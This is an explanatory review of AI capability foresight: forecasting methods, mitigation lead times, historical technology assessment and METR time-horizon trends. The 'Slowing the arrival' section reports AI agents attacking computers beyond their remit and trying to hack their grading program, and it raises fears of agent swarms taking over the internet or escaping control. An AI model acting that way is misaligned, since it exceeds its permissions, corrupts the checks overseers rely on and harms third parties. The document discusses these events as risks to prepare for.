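# Foresight research on next-generation AI capabilities and the timing of mitigations

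## What capability foresight is and who does it

Capability foresight is research into what future AI systems will be able to do. It helps people prepare, including engineers at AI companies who choose which safeguards to build, officials who draft rules, and the staff of hospitals, banks and water utilities, whose computers may one day face attacks that no AI system can yet carry out. The work is hard because AI models improve within months, while many of the preparations take years.

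In December 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert nearly five hours. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that this was above the exponential trend of earlier models. By October 2026 Benaich (2026) had described agents doing valuable work in both software and science in *The State of AI Report 2026*. The British government's AI Security Institute had also written, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk.

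### The basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do when given good prompts, suitable tools and perhaps some further training. Elicitation is researchers' term for bringing out a model's full ability. It matters because a model can have a skill and still fail a test if it was given poor instructions or refused the task.

A mitigation is anything that reduces the harm a capability can do. It can be a safeguard in the model, such as a filter that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous virus. It can also be a defensive technology, such as a program that finds and repairs software flaws before attackers can exploit them, or a law, such as one that requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The filter protects only against misuse of its own model, while repairing a software flaw stops any attacker, human or machine, from using it.

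Four lengths of time decide whether a mitigation is ready when people need it. Lead time (L) is the time it takes to design, build and deploy the mitigation. Warning time (W) runs from a usable warning to the first system that has the capability. Diffusion delay (D) runs from that first system to wide availability, for example in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. What remains is the unprotected period (U), during which the capability is widely available and the mitigation is not yet in place. If work starts on the day of the warning, then

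U = max(0, L − W − D),

and every month of hesitation after the warning eats up slack or, once the slack is gone, adds a month to U.

The diffusion delay is the easiest of these to measure, and for hacking skills it has been shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, the delay was 6 to 10 months. If a mitigation was already going to be late, the shorter delay adds two or three months without protection.

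A capability can be widely available before it has wide effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in common products, and when it starts to change society measurably. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The gaps between these stages vary widely. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues think governments should watch the earliest stage for dangerous capabilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells access to it.

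A capability threshold is a level of ability at which specified safeguards are required. It is set in advance so that people can agree on a response before the capability arrives and brings commercial pressure with it.

### Evaluating, forecasting and exploring

People often confuse three activities that address different questions. The first, evaluation, measures what a current model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member companies do this. In a relative assessment, testers compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, they infer that it poses no greater biological risk. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as the ability to coach a novice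 through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, the most demanding kind, novices attempt a proxy for a whole sequence of attack steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

Unlike the work above, a capability forecast gives a date, or at least a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict, runs a benchmark that compares language models with superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 its researchers extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that the models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Forecasts in this form are useful because they can be publicly shown to be wrong, which lets forecasters build up a record, whereas many statements about "human-level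 AI" are too vague to check this way.

Exploratory work describes several possible futures, without dates and usually without probabilities. The British Government Office for Science, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, draws the future as a cone that widens from the present towards several possible worlds, and recommends checking how a policy would fare in each. (Civil servants commonly use "foresight" only for these methods, but capability foresight also includes dated forecasts.) CFG, a European think tank, explains how it built such scenarios in its account of *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its staff listed 25 factors that might shape AI, cut them to nine, and treated each as something that either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations. They then removed those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios.

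CFG states that the scenarios are not predictive. For example, the team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought other scenarios would be more useful to policymakers, not because it considered those futures unlikely. The number of scenarios that end badly is therefore no guide to how likely a bad ending is.

### One capability from signal to tested mitigation

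Suppose the capability in question is an AI agent's ability to break, without human help, into the computers that control a town's water pumps. The case and all its numbers are invented.

Capability foresight begins with a signal, such as a university group showing that a model, guided step by step by an expert, can find one flaw in one make of pump controller. The Government Office for Science says weak signals like this start out as background noise, and this one could be missed because few people read both AI papers and water-engineering papers. A signal may also appear inside a company that keeps it private. Sarma and colleagues see a similar problem with the share of AI research that AI already does, which a company has little reason to publish if its competitors do not.

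Forecasters now study how fast agents have improved at similar tasks and give even odds that one will manage the break-in unaided within 18 months. This forecast is the usable warning, and its date is month 0. It is of little use if "break in" is vague, for example if it could mean breaking into either a simulator or a working plant. An accurate forecast can also have no effect on decisions. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because they can't tell from a probability alone what their own choices would change. The manager of a water utility, for example, needs to know which equipment to replace and by when.

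The next step is to set a threshold for action. In an if-then commitment, for example, an AI company promises that if a model succeeds in three out of ten attacks on a replica plant, it will not release the model without a filter that blocks such attacks. The commitment can fail if elicitation is weak, because a model that could have reached the threshold with better tools may score only one in ten and be released without the filter. It can also fail if people dispute whether the replica was realistic. Even when a model reaches the threshold, a response isn't guaranteed. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on benchmarks meant to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone of this sort changed policy dramatically.

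Then somebody has to build the mitigations, and their lead times differ. Suppose the filter takes 6 months, a law that gets pump controls off the public internet takes 24, and replacing the vulnerable controllers takes 36. Suppose also that the first capable system appears in month 18, exactly as forecast, and that open-weight models catch up in month 24. If everyone starts at the warning, the filter is ready a year early, the law takes effect just as the capability spreads, and the controllers are 12 months late. If everyone waits for the first capable system, the law is 18 months late and the controllers are 30 months late. The filter also arrives 6 months after the model, so the company must either hold the model back or release it without the filter.

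Last, engineers test the new defences by installing them in the replica plant and having the strongest available agent attack it. The Frontier Model Forum lists judging proposed safeguards among the uses of threat simulation. The test is misleading if the attacker is last year's model, or if it covers only the company's own filtered product, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. When a defence fails, the engineers have to return to the design, so the planned lead time needs to include months for this work.

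### Where the practice comes from

Governments tried to create institutions to foresee the effects of technology long before modern AI. In 1967 Emilio Daddario, a member of the US House of Representatives, introduced a bill for a board that would identify the undesirable side effects of applied research "in advance of their crystallization". In 1972 Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

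Some critics thought the Office of Technology Assessment's reports, which usually took 18 months or longer, were too slow for the pace of legislation (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020). Eighteen months is also much longer than a diffusion delay of 4 to 7 months. In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), Kunkle argued that tight congressional control had made the office an agency that answered requests for information rather than an independent early-warning mechanism. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken over part of the office's work and published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

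In Britain, the related practice of horizon scanning is a systematic search for threats and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. Much of its present form comes from a 2013 government review. It is meant to cover any subject on which a department might need a policy.

AI researchers had meanwhile built up their own forecasting tradition, mostly about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Participants in a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford took up the more practical question of which attacks AI would soon make possible if nobody prepared. Twenty-six authors from universities, think tanks and companies wrote the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They expected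 cheaper and more finely targeted phishing, impersonation by synthetic speech, automated hacking, manipulated video and swarms of small drones.

Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities, so their list is hard to score as a forecast. It was useful because it named specific harms that specific people could respond to. They asked AI researchers to alert those likely to be affected once a harmful use became foreseeable, and suggested assessing risks before publishing work in sensitive areas, but they had no power to enforce either recommendation.

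AI companies began making loose commitments about future capabilities in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published similar policies by April 2025. The details differ, but each policy lists capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards and describes how the company will test for them. Foresight about capabilities can therefore affect what a company does, though each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own tests and can revise its policy.

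### Who does the work in 2026

The company teams see new models first, often months before anyone else. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models, studies mitigations and publishes trends. It advises on good practice and does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears in documents from early 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American centre's position is unsettled, and in October Reuters relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

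Outside government, METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Epoch AI collects data on the inputs to AI, such as the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts repeatedly to see who changes their mind and when. RAND runs exercises in which participants play out a crisis, and also works on crisis preparations. Its *Planning and Preparedness* reports as a common finding that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it begins.

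Few people do this work, and they depend on one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same errors. They cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for. The company had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who contributed did not learn of this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Independent bodies could correct for such ties, but they need early access. That need is growing. The AI Security Institute wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

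## Why mitigations made after the fact arrive late, and when preparing early pays

An official who hears early of a possible danger has to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that both choices tend to go badly, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but knows too little about the harm to justify it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Companies have built products around the technology, customers rely on it, and people who earn a living from it resist change.

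*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling list remedies such as keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and managing entrenchment. They add that experience with similar decisions can prevent large errors even when nobody yet knows how the new technology will behave.

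The severity of the dilemma depends on the kind of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of regulation and finds a better record than the strongest form of the dilemma implies. Regulators could understand the harm from air pollution in time because the chemistry was familiar, even though the machines were new. In nuclear power and aviation, the chains of events leading to disaster were hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of expert operators could build in several layers of protection. Control has been hardest where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI arguably fits all of these descriptions, and once a model's weights are public, its operators are no longer a small group that regulators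 can supervise.

Even the successes often came late. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone started reducing their emissions. Estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened, decades after the plants opened. Acting this late is tolerable only if the damage builds slowly and nothing collapses in the meantime.

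### The pacing problem

Even if everyone understood the danger perfectly, lawmakers would still struggle to keep up. Marchant argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology is speeding up while lawmaking is, if anything, slowing down. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. Marchant expected that some problems would fall under outdated rules and others would have no meaningful oversight.

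*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, includes privacy as an example. Legislators write rules for current data practices, companies change their practices, and the wording no longer covers what the companies do.

The mismatch between the speed of technology and the speed of policy is unusually large for AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now wrote most of the leading AI companies' software, when four years earlier it could hardly program at all. A US president serves one term in that time. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) attributes both the large number of AI policy proposals and the difficulty of judging them to the combination of the pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma.

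### How a capability spreads

The time available also depends on how quickly a capability passes from its first developer to everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of this. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on computing power for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with those operations performs:

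p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year (Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

Suppose a model gains a dangerous "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford such a model. Then the largest investor can afford one, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor is far ahead and may have encountered capabilities Y and Z.

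Past rates of progress give a rough estimate of how long developers with smaller budgets take to catch up with the leader's present performance. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching a given performance about every six and a half months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget catches up in about 22 months, and one with a hundredth of it in about three and a half years.

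These figures describe the past and assume that all developers train their own models on a constant budget. The leaders have raised their spending and kept their best algorithms to themselves, which lengthens the delay. But other developers have published model weights, and unpublished weights may be stolen, either of which can shorten the delay to almost nothing. The AI Security Institute found a delay of 4 to 7 months for hacking skills, far shorter than the simple model would give for a developer on a tenth of the budget.

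Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will usually encounter a dangerous capability first. Governments can therefore concentrate their oversight on a few companies for a while and require them to share what they find. How much this helps depends on what others do before the capability spreads.

### The unprotected period

The formula from the previous section, U = max(0, L − W − D), shows how much a warning shortens the time society is unprotected. As an illustration, a mitigation might have a lead time (L) of 24 months and the capability a diffusion delay (D) of 9 months. If work begins only when the first capable system appears, society is unprotected for 24 − 0 − 9 = 15 months. With 12 months of warning (W), the gap shrinks to 3 months. If forecasters predict the capability's arrival 6 months too late, planners who counted on 12 months of warning get only 6, and the gap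 is 9 months.

Warning time can also be negative. If testers notice the capability 3 months after the first system acquired it, the warning time is −3 months and the gap is 18 months. The table adds a second column for a diffusion delay of 5 months, which is closer to the recent figures for hacking.

| When work starts | Warning time | Unprotected months if D = 9 | Unprotected months if D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
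| 12 months before the first system | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 months before, after a late forecast | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| When the first system appears | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 months after the first system | −3 | 18 | 22 |

The formula is a simplification, since capabilities spread gradually and a partial mitigation is often better than none. It also assumes that the danger comes from wide availability. If the first system could itself do the damage, for example by escaping its developer's control, the diffusion delay offers no protection and D should be zero. With 12 months of warning, the gap is then 12 months instead of 3.

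### When preparing pays

A long gap is a reason to start early only if the preparation is likely to be useful. Suppose preparing takes 10 units of resources, the capability has a 0.2 probability of arriving in time to matter, and a mitigation that fits the real threat averts a loss equivalent to 100 units. If *q* is the probability that the mitigation fits, the expected benefit is 0.2 × *q* × 100 = 20*q*. Preparing is worthwhile only if 20*q* is greater than 10, so *q* must exceed one half.

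In general, with cost C, probability of arrival p and averted loss V, preparing pays when

q > C / (pV).

If the loss were 1,000, a 5% chance of a fit would be enough to justify preparing early. If the loss were 100 but the probability of arrival were only 0.05, preparing early wouldn't be worthwhile even with a perfect fit. V should include only the loss that an early start prevents, which is roughly the harm that would have occurred during the months it removes from the unprotected period. Counting all the harm the capability could ever do would overstate the case for starting early.

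The rule also shows why a small study often comes first. Suppose the chance of a fit is 0.4, so that full preparation has an expected benefit of 8 and a cost of 10. Planners could first spend 1 on a study to find out whether the mitigation would fit. In the 40% of cases where it would, they go ahead and gain 20 − 10 = 10 on average; otherwise they stop. The expected gain is 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so the study is worthwhile even though full preparation without it is not. This works only if the study leaves enough time to build the mitigation.

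### Why the lead time is long and the warning short

Few people will pay for protection before anyone has been harmed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how an innovation's benefits are usually concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across everyone. For example, a water utility manager who replaces vulnerable pump controllers early spends a lot of money and, if all goes well, has no visible benefit to point to.

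Uncertainty adds to the delay. The article cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe. Political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, and boats take too many fish. A forecast that gives a wide range of dates for a dangerous AI capability likewise lets people favour the optimistic ones. Even clear evidence may not be enough to prompt quick action. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm.

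Governments add delays of their own. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives three reasons for slow governance: governments know less about new systems than the developers do, they can't match technology companies' salaries, and companies lobby them. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate. Purchasing rules slow even governments that want to act quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that in 2025 British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Without that access, a ministry will find it hard to judge what the models can do, let alone defend against them.

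Once a mitigation exists, people still have to adopt it. A software company may publish a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but the fix protects only the computers it is installed on. Bernardi and colleagues point out that adoption takes money, technical skill and a shared understanding of the problem among officials, companies and often the public. A small utility may have none of these. The lead time therefore lasts until the slower users have adopted the mitigation, and a laboratory or software company that works faster may barely shorten it.

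Evidence that a mitigation is needed often comes late. A model's error on its training task falls smoothly as computing power grows, but Pilz and colleagues stress that practical capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Without rigorous testing, a developer may miss a dangerous capability until many people are already using the model. Outsiders may see even less. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues reported that the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had not received access to leading models before their release, partly because institutes in several countries had trouble coordinating. After release, a model's part in any harm can be harder to trace than smoking's part in an illness. For example, an investigator may never learn that a model helped to write a fraudulent email.

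### Starting earlier

The most direct way to shorten the gap is to start preparing before the capability exists. Most objections in principle to anticipatory work are about this approach.

An early measure may fit the wrong threat or create a bad rule that is hard to remove. Rules can become entrenched, as technologies do, because companies adapt to them and then defend them. The decision rule can include this damage. If a measure that doesn't fit does further damage worth 5 in the example above, preparing is worthwhile only if 20q is greater than 10 + 5(1 − q), which raises the required chance of a fit from 0.5 to 0.6. The objection is strongest against detailed laws about systems nobody has seen, and much weaker against research, reporting duties, or a rule that expires unless the legislature renews it.

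Critics also worry that speculation about future systems distracts from harms AI already causes, and that warnings about powerful AI serve as advertising for the companies that sell it. Work on nanotechnology drew similar complaints in the 2000s. The worry about hype is fair when a writer presents a remote possibility as a certainty. It applies less to a conditional claim, such as that if agents can soon break into pump controllers unaided, utilities will need a different network design. Attention to future harms probably takes attention from present ones in some cases and not in others. A utility that repairs its old controllers is also safer against today's human attackers, but a laboratory that moves its only fairness researcher to work on hypothetical weapons has nobody left working on fairness.

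Publishing a forecast may also speed up development. If a credible forecast puts a capability 18 months away, every rival learns that it is within reach, and investors may fund work that brings it closer. In the running example, suppose that publication gives 12 months of warning but brings the capability forward by 3. The warning time is then 9 months and the gap is 6 months instead of 3, still much shorter than the 15 months without any warning. The forecast does harm if developers respond to it and defenders don't. Its effect on developers is hard to isolate, because the leading companies were racing anyway. Where the risk seems serious, forecasters can publish only a general warning and give the details privately to those who have to prepare.

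A more fundamental objection is that later AI will build better mitigations than people can build now, so early work is wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this in some cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, paying more people to search for drug candidates by hand has limited value. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, since they expect the technology to arrive when much better AI is available to help.

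Delaying a mitigation makes sense only if it shortens the lead time by more than the delay. Suppose a mitigation takes 24 months today, but AI will cut this to 12 months half a year from now. Planners who wait finish in month 18, six months sooner than those who start today. But suppose negotiation, training and installation take 18 of the 24 months and AI can't speed them up, while design takes the other 6. Even if AI cuts design to one month, planners who wait finish in month 25, one month later than those who start today. The better plan is to start the slow human work now, wherever it doesn't depend on the finished design, and leave as much of the design as possible to later AI systems.

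MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several cases where deferral fails. The danger may come before the AI that could manage it. For instance, people could use moderately capable AI to seize power in a country, and would then control the more capable AI that others had hoped to use against them. Some opportunities also close early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now and may agree on new rules for outer space by around 2027. The last major space agreement has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival powers might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources that advanced AI makes available to a 20% chance of getting everything, but the winner has no reason to offer that deal afterwards.

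Early work can also make defensive AI available sooner. Researchers can collect the data that a specialised defensive model will need, and governments can change purchasing rules to let officials use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months' advantage could be enormously useful in an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up research so much that decades of progress happen in years or months.

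### Slowing the arrival

Another way to gain time is to delay the capability. Amodei proposed this for the whole industry in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

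The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to make models safer.

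Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The formula has the same limitation, because delaying the capability by 12 months adds 12 months to the warning time only if people work on the mitigation during the delay.

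Coordination also matters, because if one company slows down alone and its nearest rival is 3 months behind, the capability arrives at most 3 months later. That is why Amodei offered to admit evaluators unilaterally but wanted speed limits to cover the whole industry. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of industry commitments, had advocated similar steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei then outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. The essay rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

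In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower race. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. An agreement among the leading companies could protect their position as well as the public, so the objection is mainly about who sets the pace and who can check it, and it doesn't settle whether a slower pace would help.

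Governments and companies can also slow a capability's spread after it has arrived. Under staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend, a company gives access first to a small group and then gradually to more people. This lengthens the diffusion delay and lets the company watch how people use the model. The delay can't last indefinitely. As AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the cost of matching any fixed level of ability keeps falling, even though the cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

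Toner compares trying to keep a fixed AI capability from terrorists forever to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where a weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on the AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective. Toner still values the months or years before open models catch up, and supports limited efforts to extend that period.

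### Speeding up the defence

Toner recommends making good use of the delay instead of permanent restriction. An "adaptation buffer" is the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers can't yet do it. It starts earlier if forecasts improve and ends later if the abilities spread more slowly. In the terms used here, the buffer is W + D, so a mitigation arrives on time if its lead time is no longer than the buffer. Toner's suggestions include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the newest models' abilities into defensive software before equivalent abilities spread, and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics.

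Some of these measures are examples of differential technology development, the idea that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the speed of progress, so this approach differs from slowing AI in general. For example, a program that finds and repairs software flaws does the most good if defenders have it before attackers have a program that exploits them. The leading developers are well placed to provide such a repair program, since they reach each new level of performance first in Pilz and colleagues' model.

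That advantage doesn't carry over to every field. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Where attack is inherently easier than defence, a lead in AI may not protect against it, and they want governments to develop ways to restrict such capabilities before they spread. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a skill reaches a ceiling, because others can then catch up.

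Many useful protections involve no AI. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. They trace the path from a harmful use, through the first harm, to its wider effects, and look for places to interrupt it. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which discourages the attempt (avoidance). It can restrict sensitive files to very few people and train staff to recognise such emails, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, which makes the stolen files less useful to a foreign buyer (remedy).

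Adaptation measures keep working when safeguards inside a model fail, as they often do. Small teams with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards cheaply, and some developers release models without any. Adaptation also avoids a trade-off of restricting models, since a filter that blocks questions about viruses hinders medical students as well as terrorists. But adaptation tends to need cooperation from many more people than a filter does, so its lead times can be long.

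Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, would rather build resilience than rely on predictions. Their approach has much to recommend it. Backup power, for example, keeps a hospital running whether a storm, a human hacker or an AI agent brought down the grid. Under the decision rule, such a measure has a high chance of fitting the problem that arises, and it may be worthwhile even if the forecast capability never arrives. Planners also have methods for choosing measures that do reasonably well across many possible futures.

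Still, resilience doesn't remove the need to look ahead. No government can strengthen everything at once, and backup generators don't protect against a new pathogen. Someone has to judge which weaknesses a coming capability will expose and which repairs take longest. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt. They describe a repeating cycle that starts with forecasting and assessing risks, then moves to choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) addresses measurement, starting by defining the resilience a society wants against the shocks it expects. A forecast with the wrong date can still be useful if it identifies the right weakness.

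Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, or the necessary changes might be too hard to make. Somebody might also discover a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. That capability would spread almost immediately and without warning, so only defences already in place would help.

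## Extrapolating benchmark and time-horizon trends

The simplest way to forecast capabilities is to plot past results against time and extend the line. This needs a measure that stays informative for years, and single benchmarks rarely do. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test can only compare models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Two models that both score 100% may differ greatly, and models improve so fast that they spend little time in the informative middle range. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. It stays informative longer because testers can keep adding longer tasks.

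### How METR computes a time horizon

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert needs 2 hours and another 8, it counts as a 4-hour task. If nobody has finished a task while being timed, researchers estimate its length.

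METR then gives an AI model tools, such as the ability to run commands, and spends some time on elicitation with a small set of practice tasks. The resulting agent attempts each test task six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs where the agent passed without doing the work, and correct their scores.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task and *p* the agent's chance of success, METR assumes that

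p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

The left side is the odds of success. *h* is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length *h* has even odds, and β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 4 hours and β is 1. A 1-hour task then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, so the agent's 80% time horizon is 1 hour. A 16-hour task has a 20% chance of success. The probability of success follows a falling S-shaped (logistic) curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR picks the *h* and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on randomly redrawn sets of tasks and attempts.

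The two horizons can be far apart. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

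The time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so a 2-hour task is one that a new employee could do in 2 hours. Somebody who knows the code well might need much less time.

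### Fitting the trend

METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The doubling time *d* is the period in which it doubles. A horizon of H₀ today grows in *m* months to

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Progress might eventually level off, but METR has seen no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. The fit's only input is the release date, whereas a scaling law relates a model's error to the compute, data or parameters used in training. The trend will therefore hold only as long as whatever has been driving progress continues.

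In November 2025, the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, as METR had found for 2019 to 2025, it would reach about 18 hours 13 months later, in December 2026. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 61 hours by then.

Much depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR's January 2026 estimates of the doubling time, extended over the same 13 months, give a wide range of answers:

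| Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 20 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 41 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 110 hours |

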